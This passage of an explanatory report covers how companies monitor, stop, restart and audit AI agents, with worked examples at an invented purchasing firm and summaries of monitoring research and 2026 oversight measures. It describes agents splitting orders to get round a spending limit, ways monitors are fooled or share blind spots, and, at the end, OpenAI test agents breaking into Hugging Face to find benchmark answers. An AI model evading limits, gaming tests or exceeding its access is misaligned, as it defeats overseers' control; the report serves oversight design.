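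Restarting on a timer, as markets do after a halt, is reasonable for an agent only if the cause of the stop is likely to go away on its own, such as when a supplier's website is overloaded. A 15-minute market halt gives traders time to absorb news, and they may make different decisions when they return, but a faulty purchasing agent will still have the same fault 15 minutes later.

The magnet effect occurs only when someone expects a halt and would lose from it. Agents that don't know how close a limit is have no reason to hurry. But if the invented company lets its agents see how much remains of a shared €100,000 budget, and tells each to restock before midnight, they might order earlier as the money runs low. This is speculation by analogy, because the market studies are about traders with their own interests at stake. The company could avoid the risk by giving each agent a separate share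 of the budget.

Chen's warning about normal volatility also applies, because spending rises for good reasons during the annual stocktake. Below the hard limit, duplicate orders and unmatched invoices are therefore better reasons to stop the agent than high total spending.

### Legal duties to be able to stop

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require developers of high-risk AI systems to give the people who oversee them a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Article 26 will require organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to suspend use if they have reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

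Neither duty applies yet. In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act so that these requirements take effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses it lists, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover, such as lifts and medical devices. Most systems already on the market by the relevant date will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

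Ordering toner isn't on the list of high-risk uses, so both articles probably wouldn't apply to the invented company's purchasing agents. They would apply to an agent that ranked job applicants, and the company would then have to work out what a safe state is for a half-finished ranking, because the Act doesn't define one for each use.

Singapore's voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, advises organisations to plan how they will take a malfunctioning agent offline and limit the damage it can do.

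### A proposed standard for intervention

A legal duty to stop a system is easier to meet if different companies' agents respond to the same signal. In July 2026, Wu and co-authors submitted their draft on this problem to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The draft covers agents that manage communications networks. It describes problems and proposes areas for work, but doesn't yet specify a protocol. Anybody can submit such a draft, and this one expires in January 2027 unless somebody updates or replaces it.

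The draft's main complaint is that an authority outside an agent's own software has no standard way to send it a stop signal and be sure of a response. Most existing methods also offer only a choice between running and not running. The draft calls for a wider range:

- redirecting the agent to a safer course
- restricting what it may do
- saving its state at a checkpoint
- suspending a task
- undoing earlier actions
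- ending the agent's operation

It also points out that OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for recording what software does, has no way to indicate that an agent has suspended a risky step and is waiting for a person's approval. At the invented company, a monitor that relied on OpenTelemetry records might mistake such an agent for one that had crashed.

The draft claims that no existing mechanism continuously checks an agent's behaviour against policies and automatically triggers a proportionate response. That seems too strong, since auto mode does this within one product, but the claim is fair for agents from different companies. The draft also leaves a serious security question open, because someone who wanted to disrupt a company could misuse a universal stop signal, and its security section only refers to another document.

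### Who may restart agents, and on what evidence

A wrongful stop usually costs time, while a wrongful restart can repeat the original harm. It therefore makes sense to let many people stop an agent but fewer restart it. At the invented company, any employee might be allowed to pause a purchasing agent. The rules for restarting could depend on how far the stop reached:

| Stop action | Who may restart | Evidence needed |
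|---|---|---|
| Refused call | The agent, within its limit on refusals | A different action that passes the checks |
| Paused session | The person who assigned the task | The reason for the pause, and the status of unfinished orders |
| Withdrawn credentials or isolated agent | The agent's technical owner and a security reviewer | The cause, a clean memory, and a successful trial |
| Halted group or fleet | A senior manager who isn't responsible for purchasing targets | All of the above, plus a reconciled list of payments |

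An agent shouldn't be able to lift its own pause or persuade another agent to lift it. The evidence should come from the gateway and the bank, not from the agent.

Finding the cause matters because a plausible repair can make things worse, as Knight's did. A company can test a repair by letting the agent propose purchases without sending them. Suppose the agent's error rate had risen from 2% to 5%, and the company accepts the repair if at most 8 of 300 proposed purchases contain errors. An agent that is back at 2% would pass about 85% of the time, while one still at 5% would pass about 3% of the time. An agent that makes 5,000 purchases a day would propose 300 in less than an hour and a half, though a person would take longer to check them.

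The trial can't show that rare, severe errors are gone. If the agent had sent one large payment to a fraudster, 300 correct toner orders would be poor evidence that it was safe. The company would need to recreate the circumstances of that payment and confirm that the agent now refuses to make it, or at least that the payment rule blocks it.

After a fleet halt, the order in which things restart also matters. In the stock market, each share normally has to reopen on its main exchange before it can trade on others, so that they have a reliable price to work from. The invented company could similarly restore the supplier register first, then the agents that update it, and then the agents that make payments. It could begin with 5 of the 200 agents under tighter spending limits, and add more once those agents' orders match their requests. Starting with five would leave the company much less to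 correct if the monitor had to stop them again.

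## Changing controls on the evidence of monitoring

An agent that restarts under the same rules may cause the same problem again. The monitor's records can help a company write better rules, but an alarm alone doesn't show which rule to change or how.

### Finding the cause of a group of alarms

Suppose the invented company's agents may place orders of up to €500 on an office manager's authority. In one week, the monitor raises 64 alarms about their orders. Some are for an invoice that matches no single order, and others are for an agent that placed unusually many orders in an hour. A program groups alarms that share a manager, a supplier and a day, and 52 of them fall into 19 groups. In each group, agents had placed several orders of less than €500 that totaled more than €500.

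A clerk then reads the trajectories. In 3 of the 19 groups, the manager had asked for several unrelated things. In the other 16, an agent had proposed one larger order, the gateway had refused it with the message "Limit: €500 per order", and the agent had split the purchase. On Monday, the company had introduced that wording in place of an instruction to ask the manager. In the week before the change, 1 of 38 refusals led to a split, compared with 16 of 40 in the week after, so the new wording is probably the cause.

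Causes are often harder to find than this because they come well before the first visible symptom. In *AgentTether*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 78 failed runs by agents in a simulated bank. The first wrong or missing action came a median of four required steps before the failure showed. In 72% of cases, the parts of the run picked out by their automatic search included this action. But the search's best single guess was off by a median of 5.5 steps, hardly better than the median of 6 for a simple method that favours the latest steps. A person should therefore check any cause that a program suggests.

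Szpruch, Sudjianto and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Runtime Governance for Agentic AI in Financial Services*, warn that an organisation that doesn't know the cause of a problem can only tighten every control, which is costly and often ineffective. The invented company might have cut the limit to €250 for all 200 agents, which would have delayed many good orders and given agents more reason to split orders.

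### Testing and approving a new rule

The company restores the old message. It also wants a spending rule, in case agents split purchases for some other reason. The purchasing team drafts two versions and applies them to the past four weeks of records, which contain 20,000 orders and 20 known split purchases.

| Draft rule | Split purchases stopped | Acceptable purchases stopped |
|---|---|---|
| An agent may order at most €500 from one supplier in 24 hours | 17 of 20 | 460 |
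| All orders for one request may total at most €500 | 20 of 20 | 30 |

The first draft misses three purchases that two agents had split between them, and it also stops agents that combine unrelated requests. The second draft is clearly better, but its perfect score on the 20 cases is weak evidence because the rule was based on those same cases.

Recorded runs also can't show how an agent would respond to a refusal. The agent might ask the manager, as intended, or buy from another supplier. Running the agents again in a recreated situation, as OpenAI did with its long-running model, gives them a chance to respond.

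Next, the company runs the second draft for two weeks without enforcing it. The monitor notes which orders it would have stopped and lets them through. It flags 3 split purchases and 18 acceptable ones, 11 of them from a maintenance team that started using the agents only this month. The team's manager routinely authorises up to €2,000 per repair. The purchasing team therefore replaces the flat €500 with the amount authorised for each request:

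```
if  orders already placed for this request + proposed order
    > amount the manager authorised for this request
then hold the order and ask the manager
```

This version would have flagged only 7 acceptable purchases in the two weeks, and it still catches all 20 of the original splits.

Szpruch and colleagues recommend that the team running an AI system propose the system's limits and that a separate risk team challenge and approve them. At the invented company, a risk officer in the finance department receives the alarm groups, the suspected cause and both sets of test results. She might ask what happens when a manager forgets to state an amount, and approve the rule only after the team adds a default of €500.

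The split purchases remain useful as test cases after approval. Szpruch and colleagues want incidents and near misses to become regression tests, which check that a later change hasn't brought back an old problem. Any future version of the rule would have to stop the 20 splits and allow the maintenance team's 11 purchases.

### RiskGate's rule for allowing an action

Some designs adjust limits automatically. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, propose one called RiskGate, which starts from this rule:

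```
allow an action if  S ≥ B + ε

S = the agent's estimated capacity to act correctly
B = an estimated upper bound on risk the monitor can't observe directly
ε = a safety margin
```

If S is 0.8, B is 0.5 and the margin is 0.1, the agent is allowed to act, but not if B rises to 0.75. The estimate of S depends mainly on how well an action fits the agent's normal behaviour. B combines drift (measured by KL divergence), unequal treatment of groups of people, and harm that appears only in a sequence of actions.

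Marín and Chaudhary call this a design principle. The software they describe runs a series of checks before each action instead of subtracting B from S. One check is whether drift exceeds its limit. Any check can block the action, and no later check can reverse the block.

A separate check looks for dangerous sequences. In the paper's example, somebody attempts five transfers of $4,800 to the same account, each below the $5,000 threshold for a second person's approval. Drift stays far below its limit, and each transfer passes the ordinary checks. The sequence check blocks the fifth transfer because the payments together exceed $5,000. By then $19,200 has been sent, although the rule's stated conditions were met at the third transfer.

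### The viability index and the forecast

RiskGate summarises the state of the system in a viability index, which runs from −1 to 1:

```
index = 0.5 × drift margin
      + 0.3 × fairness margin
      + 0.2 × stability margin
```

Each margin is the unused share of a limit. Stability refers to the part of RiskGate that learns thresholds, not to the agent. In a second example, an agent screens loan applications and gradually starts blocking applicants from a minority group at a higher rate than the rest. After 300 applications, the difference in block rates is 0.156 and the limit is 0.25, which leaves a fairness margin of 0.376. The other margins are 0.960 and 0.833, so the index is 0.76.

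To forecast when the index will reach zero, RiskGate fits a straight line to its last 50 values and extends it. Here the index falls by 0.000624 per application:

```
0.76 / 0.000624 ≈ 1,220 applications left
```

But the agent would break the fairness limit after about 180 more applications. The forecast is almost seven times too long because the two healthy margins raise the average. The paper calls the forecast conservative because it gives an upper bound on the time left, but in a warning system, overestimating the time left is the dangerous error. In the example, RiskGate steps in early only because it has a separate target for the difference in block rates. Marín and Chaudhary suggest forecasting each margin separately, which would largely fix this.

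### A controller that never relaxes

RiskGate's automatic controller, called the Autopilot, tightens limits if the index falls below 0.3, if the forecast is too short or if the system breaks any single limit. If a limit is already as strict as its settings permit, the controller stops the system instead. It can never loosen a limit. Marín and Chaudhary prove that the controller always has a permitted action, but this follows directly from its being allowed to stop the system at any time. They acknowledge that the proof doesn't show the controller can keep agents working safely.

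A separate component can still loosen the drift thresholds over time. It tries different thresholds and gradually favours those that have earned the most points:

| | Block | Allow |
|---|---|---|
| Real anomaly | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Normal action | −2.0 | +0.5 |

Missing an anomaly or blocking needlessly loses 2.5 points relative to the right decision, so blocking scores better on average only if an anomaly is more likely than not. This equal penalty is hard to reconcile with the paper's argument that missed fraud does far more harm than a needless block.

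Marín and Chaudhary have not tested RiskGate empirically. They report no measured detection rates, false positive rates or delays, and the numbers in their examples are assumptions. They compared the design on paper with 11 documented agent failures and rated its coverage high for two, partial for eight and low for one. They gave the low rating to a case of agents working together, because RiskGate watches each agent separately.

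### AgentTether: correcting a second attempt

Researchers have tested other systems that change what an agent does instead of changing its limits. AgentTether, the source of the failure analysis above, acts only after an agent has failed a task. It looks for the step that caused the failure, and a language model turns the diagnosis into short instructions for the next attempt.

Agents tend to stop following such instructions. In attempts that received them only at the start, half the agents had violated at least one by the 13th tool call. AgentTether can therefore also intervene during the new attempt, for example if the agent repeats an identical call, strays from its goal or skips a required correction. It leaves a minimum gap between interventions. Once the agent has made the required changes, AgentTether corrects it only to break loops.

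Zhao and colleagues tested it on 261 simulated customer service tasks in retail, air travel and banking. Agents built on Qwen3.7-max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, failed 123 tasks on the first attempt and had up to three more attempts at each of those.

| Method | Failed tasks repaired | Banking tasks repaired | Tokens per task | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retry without feedback | 53 of 123 | 22 of 83 | 1.38 million | 16.3 |
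| Instructions before each retry | 74 of 123 | 39 of 83 | 1.15 million | 13.5 |
| Instructions and interventions | 85 of 123 | 49 of 83 | 1.20 million | 15.6 |

Interventions also did some harm. In banking, they fixed 13 tasks that instructions alone had not, but 3 tasks that instructions alone had fixed now failed. Those 3 received an average of 29.3 interventions, compared with 11.3 for the 13 successes. Zhao and colleagues think that repeated warnings about a necessary action led agents to make new plans instead of carrying it out. With only three cases, it is also possible that difficult tasks get more warnings.

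The experiment included only tasks that had already failed, so it can't measure how often interventions would spoil a run that was going well. A simulated bank can also be reset before each attempt, whereas the invented company would have to cancel any wrong orders before trying again.

### LivePlan: correcting a first attempt

*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes LivePlan, which corrects coding agents during their first attempt. LivePlan uses fixed rules to detect ten warning signs. For five of them, such as submitting a repair without testing it or looping, it blocks the agent's next step. For the other five, such as spending more than seven steps in a row searching for a bug, it only gives advice. The advice is either a stock message or a suggestion from a stronger language model, which LivePlan consults at most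 once every five steps. After five blocks in a row, LivePlan lets the agent proceed.

Liu and colleagues separated detection from advice because a model that has to give advice tends to find something wrong. They compared LivePlan with three alternatives on the Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a collection of real software problems. The last two columns add up the results for all three models.

| Method | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | MiniMax-M2.5 | Failures turned into successes | Successes turned into failures |
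|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 21.8% | 13.2% | 52.5% | – | – |
| New plan after a full attempt | 18.8% | 18.2% | 50.4% | 63 | 60 |
| Fixed rules with stock advice | 25.0% | 18.9% | 54.2% | 68 | 44 |
| Advice every five steps | 28.8% | 26.1% | 54.5% | 99 | 44 |
| LivePlan | 34.1% | 28.4% | 58.0% | 92 | 11 |

Regular advice rescued slightly more failing runs than LivePlan but caused four times as many otherwise successful runs to fail. LivePlan's advantage therefore came mainly from leaving successful runs alone. LivePlan raised the average cost of a task from $0.05 to $0.15 with DeepSeek-V3 and from $0.78 to $1.04 with Gemini, but the cost with MiniMax stayed at $0.24.

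Some results would have changed without any intervention, because an agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on tasks where the unassisted agent got the same result twice. On those tasks, LivePlan's gains were 3 to 10 percentage points, compared with 5 to 15 on all tasks. Chance may explain part of the original gain, although tasks with consistent results may also be harder to influence.

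### When correction does more harm than good

Whether intervening helps depends on how often the agent would have succeeded anyway:

```
change in success rate = (1 − s) × r − s × d

s = success rate without interventions
r = share of failures that interventions rescue
d = share of successes that interventions spoil
```

Suppose the invented company's agents get 98% of purchases right and interventions fix half of the failures. The interventions help overall only if they spoil fewer than about 1% of the good purchases.

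*Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) found this pattern across several models and benchmarks. Advice from a language model hurt the performance of agents that usually succeeded, sometimes drastically. When agents usually failed, the advice improved their performance by only 1 to 3 percentage points. Better predictions of failure helped little if an agent responded badly to correction. Estimates of r and d from a small pilot correctly predicted where intervention would help.

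Liu and colleagues' results are more favourable. MiniMax-M2.5 already solved 74% of tasks on an older benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, and LivePlan still added 5 points. LivePlan's fixed rules may explain the difference between the two papers' results, but the papers also used different agents and tasks. The invented company should run its own pilot before it lets a monitor correct agents that mostly work well.

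### Should a monitor loosen its own limits?

Marín and Chaudhary oppose automatic loosening because somebody could exploit it. Suppose an agent's drift measures 0.06 against a limit of 0.085, a margin of 29%. If an attacker tricks the monitor into raising the limit to 0.12, the margin grows to 50%, and the agent looks safer although its behaviour hasn't changed. They also argue that a person can reverse a needless block, whereas the harm from a wrongly permitted action may be permanent.

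That second argument is only partly right. If the monitor at the invented company refuses an order for packaging needed for Friday's shipments, approving the order on Monday won't get those shipments out on time.

Tightening can also reinforce itself. If the controller lowers the limit from 0.085 to 0.07 while drift stays at 0.06, the margin shrinks from 29% to 14%. The smaller margin lowers the viability index, which can trigger more tightening. Marín and Chaudhary acknowledge that the forecast can't distinguish this effect from real drift. They also describe a loop in which strict limits block more actions, the system counts the blocks as anomalies, and the anomalies seem to justify the strict limits.

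Even without such a loop, changes in one direction add up. If a false alarm each month cuts an agent's €1,500 daily spending limit by 10%, the limit falls to €523 after ten months.

Automatic loosening could correct these mistakes, but the evidence for it is often poor. After a quiet month, the company can't tell whether the agents have improved or the strict limit has prevented harm, because it never finds out what would have happened if the refused orders had gone through. Small increases can also make bad behaviour normal, much as an updating baseline can absorb slow drift. Five increases of 10%, none of which looks large by itself, would raise the €1,500 limit to €2,416.

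A common compromise is to let the monitor tighten limits automatically but require a person to approve any loosening. This prevents an attacker from loosening a limit by deceiving only the monitor. But an attacker could still set off alarms until the limits are so tight that the agents can't work.

The compromise also keeps useful work going only if people review the changes quickly enough. If the monitor tightens 20 limits a week and a manager reviews 12, 80 of the tightened limits will still be unreviewed after ten weeks. The company could set a minimum for each limit and not count the monitor's own blocks as evidence for further tightening. It could also let automatic changes expire after a few days unless a person extends them. Expiry would loosen a limit automatically, but only to the last level a person approved. For payments, the company should probably keep the stricter limit until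 somebody has reviewed it, because an attacker could wait for it to expire.

Human approval protects against gradual loosening only if the reviewer examines the evidence. Reviewers could come to approve requests to loosen limits as routinely as users accepted Claude Code's permission requests, which was nearly always. The reviewer should therefore see the total change since the original limit, along with a random sample of refused orders. If none of 50 sampled orders was harmful, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of such orders are. That might be enough evidence to loosen a limit on toner orders, but not one on payments to new suppliers.

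## Independence of the monitor and checks on it

A person who reviews a limit relies on the monitor's records. If the same fault affects the monitor and the agents, those records may look normal while the agents do harm. Running the monitor as a separate program prevents some shared faults, but not all.

### What a monitor can share with its agents

A monitor can share its operator, its infrastructure, its information or its AI model with the agents it watches.

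Suppose the purchasing director at the invented company operates both the agents and the monitor, and her bonus depends on how quickly orders go out. In a busy December the monitor holds 300 orders a day, so she doubles the spending limits. She needs nobody else's approval, and in January the company finds that much of the extra spending went on duplicate orders. If the finance department had operated the monitor, she would have had to persuade somebody who gains nothing from fast orders to raise the limits.

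The monitor might also run in the same cloud account as the agents, under the same administrator login. An agent told to delete unused programs could then mistake the monitor for one and delete it.

The monitor and the agents may rely on the same information, which is easy to overlook. If both use price data that wrongly lists a €480 chair at €840, an agent will accept an offer of €840 and the monitor will confirm that the price is normal.

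A monitor built on the same model as the agent it watches can misread things in the same way. For example, suppose a German supplier lists a machine at "€1.250", meaning €1,250. The agent reads this as €1.25 and orders 20 machines, expecting to pay €25 instead of €25,000. The monitor may well misread the price too.

Removing one of these dependencies doesn't remove the others. The company could hire an outside firm that runs the monitor on separate servers with a separate login, and then discover that the monitor uses the same AI model as 120 of the agents.

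### Common-cause failure

A common-cause failure is one fault that disables two safeguards at once, or a safeguard and the system it guards. Suppose the company has two monitors, and each misses 10% of harmful payments:

```
unrelated misses:      0.10 × 0.10        = 0.01     1%
30% of misses shared:  0.03 + 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.0349   about 3.5%
```

In the second case, 3 percentage points of each monitor's 10% miss rate come from a shared cause, so both monitors miss those payments. Their other misses are unrelated. Out of 1,000 harmful payments, about 35 get past both monitors instead of 10.

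Once a company has two monitors, it gains more by making them less alike than by adding a third. A third monitor with the same shared weakness would reduce the joint miss rate only to about 3.0%. Keeping two monitors and cutting the shared part of their misses from 30% to 10% would reduce it to 1.8%.

To measure how often two monitors miss the same harmful cases, the company has to give both the same test cases and count how many get past both. This overlap cannot be calculated from their separate miss rates.

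### Protection and control in industry

Safety engineers have dealt with this problem for decades. IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 adapts it to plants such as refineries. Both distinguish the control system, which runs the plant, from the protection system, which brings it to a safe state when control fails.

A control system might keep a chemical reactor at 180°C, while a protection system with its own temperature sensor, computer and valve cuts off the heating at 220°C. If they shared a sensor and it stuck at 170°C, the control system would keep heating the reactor and the protection system would never cut off the heating. Under IEC 61511, the two should therefore be separate unless engineers can show that sharing a part doesn't compromise the protection. At the invented company, the bank's own records would serve as the separate sensor,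 and an order gateway that the monitor can close without the agents' software would serve as the separate valve.

IEC 61508 also includes a method for estimating what share of failures has a common cause. For hardware, engineers usually estimate 10% or less, well below the 30% in the example above.

The standard grades a rarely needed safeguard by how often it fails when it is needed. The lowest grade requires fewer than 1 failure in 10, and the highest fewer than 1 in 10,000. Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of overeager actions, so it wouldn't reach the lowest grade. The comparison is loose, though, because the classifier works constantly, and the standard also regulates how engineers design and test a safeguard.

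The computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed the Simplex design in the 1990s. It switches to a backup controller instead of only stopping the main one. A complex controller normally runs the system, while a simple one that engineers can verify thoroughly stands by. A decision program switches to the simple controller when the system is about to leave the range from which that controller can recover. Sha gave the Boeing 777 as an example because its flight computers could fall back on control rules based on those of the older 747.

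The invented company could keep a small program that orders standard items in fixed quantities from suppliers under contract. If the company uses 10 boxes of packaging a day and delivery takes three days, the monitor has to switch to this program while at least 30 boxes remain, because with fewer even a perfect backup can't prevent a shortage. The design suits routine purchasing, but an agent that negotiates contracts or answers complaints has no obvious simple substitute.

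### Language models that make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether models from different suppliers make different mistakes, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
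|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

When two models came from the same company, their agreement on errors rose by only 6.6 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 2.2 on the second. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

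Part of this agreement probably comes from the questions, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. The percentages also can't replace the 30% in the earlier calculation, because they don't measure how often two models fail on the same question.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Some of that correlation reflects events that nobody could have predicted, rather than flaws the models share. For example, three excellent forecasters who all gave a fair coin a 50% chance of heads would make identical errors on every toss.

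For monitoring, the more direct question is how a model judges another model's work. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, first measured how similar two models are:

```
similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracy would agree. If each is 90% accurate, they would agree on at least 81% of questions because both are usually right. If two models with that accuracy actually agree on 90.5%, their similarity is about 0.5. A similarity of zero means that they are no more alike than unrelated models. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to each answer.

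The researchers then had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. The judged models' accuracy explains some of this, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for it. For example, the largest Qwen model in the test marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version, which had an answer key, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

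Kim and colleagues explain how this happens. A judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake, and it marks down a better model for correct answers that the judge would have got wrong. The experiments used exam questions and older models, so the numbers won't apply to purchasing, but the mechanism could.

### A strong related monitor or a weaker different one

Suppose the invented company can choose between a strong monitor from the same model family as its agents and a weaker one from a different family. Some of the agents' harmful actions come from blind spots that the whole family shares. The miss rates might be:

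| Monitor | Harm from shared blind spots | Other harm |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, same family | 80% | 5% |
| Weaker, different family | 20% | 20% |

If a fifth of the harmful actions come from shared blind spots, each monitor misses 20% of them overall. Above that share, the weaker monitor is the better choice. Using both would reduce the miss rate to 4% if their misses are otherwise unrelated, but the company would also get false alarms from both.

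An ordinary test could easily favour the wrong monitor. If the company wrote its own harmful test cases and none involved a shared blind spot, the strong monitor would miss 5% of them and the weaker one 20%. The company should include real mistakes by its own agents in the test.

The research gives some reason to doubt that a second language model will be different enough. Capable models tend to share errors, and a weak one may miss too much. It is probably better to use the strongest available judge for questions of meaning, and to add fixed rules and outside records that don't depend on a language model. A rule that compares the supplier's invoice with the authorised amount will catch the €25,000 before anybody pays for the 20 machines, however the agent and the judge read the price.

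### Monitors from the platform supplier

In its February 2026 guide, as quoted by Orchid Security in The Hacker News, Gartner expects companies to require "independent guardian agent layers that operate across clouds, platforms, identity systems, and data environments". The main reason is that a cloud provider can supervise agents on its own platform, but not the work they delegate to agents elsewhere. If the invented company's agents ran on two platforms, neither platform's monitor could enforce a €100,000 budget shared across both. A supplier also has a commercial reason to delay reporting its own agents' failures.

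The case for built-in monitors is that they see more and act faster. Orchid, which sells an independent product, concedes that modules inside a platform are often easier to turn on and can respond faster. An AI developer can also read its models' full reasoning, which it may not show to customers.

A company can use a built-in monitor together with its own. The built-in monitor could refuse individual actions, while the company's monitor adds up spending across platforms and can withdraw credentials without the supplier's cooperation. The article includes no measurements of either monitor, so a company would have to measure for itself how much each one catches.

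### Checking that the monitor works

A separate safeguard can fail without anybody noticing, because it is normally idle. In December 2005, a petrol tank at the Buncefield depot in England overflowed, and the fuel vapour exploded. The tank's gauge had stuck. A separate switch should have stopped the filling, but it did not work because nobody had fitted the padlock needed to hold its test lever in place.

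The simplest check on a monitor is a heartbeat, a signal that it sends at regular intervals. If the invented company's monitor sends one every ten seconds and the order gateway reacts after three missing signals, the fleet carries out about 350 actions in the meantime. A monitor can keep sending heartbeats while examining nothing, so it helps to include in each heartbeat the number of the last record examined, which the gateway can compare with its own count.

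Planted test cases measure whether the monitor still recognises harm. An employee could add ten harmful orders a day to the real ones, and the gateway would cancel any that the monitor let through. If the monitor missed 10 of the first 100, its true miss rate on such cases would probably lie between 5 and 18%. If the monitor broke down completely, the tests would show it within hours, since a monitor that normally misses 10% of cases has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing three given cases in a row. The people who tune the monitor shouldn't know which cases are planted, or they may tune it to those cases.

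Outsiders can find weaknesses that routine tests don't cover. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents and had found several new vulnerabilities.

The monitor's logs also need protection from both the agents and the people who run the monitor. The company can store the logs where both can add records but neither can change or delete them. It can also give each record a digital fingerprint calculated from its contents and the previous record's fingerprint. Anyone who altered a record would then have to recalculate every later fingerprint, and an auditor who had saved a copy of one of those fingerprints would notice the change. These measures protect records only after they are written, so they don't prevent false entries.

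Finally, the company has to decide what happens when the monitor stops responding. A monitor that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes a month, during which the fleet carries out roughly 30,000 actions. The gateway could hold payments and let price searches continue. Anyone able to disable the monitor could stop all purchasing if the gateway held everything, or make unchecked payments if it held nothing. The simple ordering program could take over orders for urgent supplies.

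These checks also limit the problem of who monitors the monitor. The program that counts heartbeats may be only a few lines long, so a person can read and test all of it. An outside auditor can check what the company's own staff might prefer not to examine, such as who loosened a limit and whether anyone has tested the fleet halt.

### Outside scrutiny of AI developers

AI developers carry out much of the testing of their own models and safeguards. Several moves in 2026 were meant to bring in outsiders. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported the next day. It has four layers:

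- technical controls inside the company
- an internal team that checks whether the controls, monitoring and detection work
- an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same things
- an independent board committee that receives reports

Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the accord doesn't establish a common, government-appointed auditor or prescribe a testing method. Two companies could therefore both keep their promise with audits of very different quality.

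Earlier in September, Anthropic promised to embed outside evaluators with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. The terms that followed differ a good deal, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
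|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI |
| What the company may withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty |
| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly | Independent conclusions; OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence |

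Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also says that an independent evaluator shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic's choice of the consulting firm Accenture as another evaluator is hard to reconcile with this definition. The two companies already run a joint business group, and Anthropic will pay for the evaluation, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

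OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced a pilot with four organisations. In the most direct check on a monitor, METR is to examine whether OpenAI's own systems recognise dangerous behaviour, though Infobae reported that the scope was still under discussion.

Critics say the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen them. The criticism seems fair. Apollo's staff are outsiders, but OpenAI decides which employees they may talk to and has a say in which records they receive, so their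 information isn't independent. As a useful safeguard, Apollo will publish which questions it couldn't assess, according to the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

Even auditors with good access may have too much to read. The outside researchers who investigated OpenAI's July incident had six days on site and delegated much of their analysis to AI agents. They considered the agents' judgment significantly worse than human researchers', according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). An audit done this way could have the same blind spots as the systems it examines.

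Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits. Under Senate Bill 315, signed in July 2026, developers of the most advanced models must have an independent third party audit their compliance with the law and assess their internal controls every year. The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). It applies to developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* adds that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

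Much of the auditor's work is checking whether a developer follows its own published safety framework, which DLA Piper (2026) lists among the law's main requirements. A developer whose framework sets low requirements for its monitors might therefore pass the audit with weak ones. The law does not require audits of companies that only use agents, such as the invented company, so they would have to commission their own.

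## Warnings that did not stop OpenAI's agents in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this. The agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether an AI model can find and exploit weaknesses in software, and some of them looked for the answers elsewhere. By then, OpenAI's staff had known for more than six weeks that its agents were getting past their restrictions.

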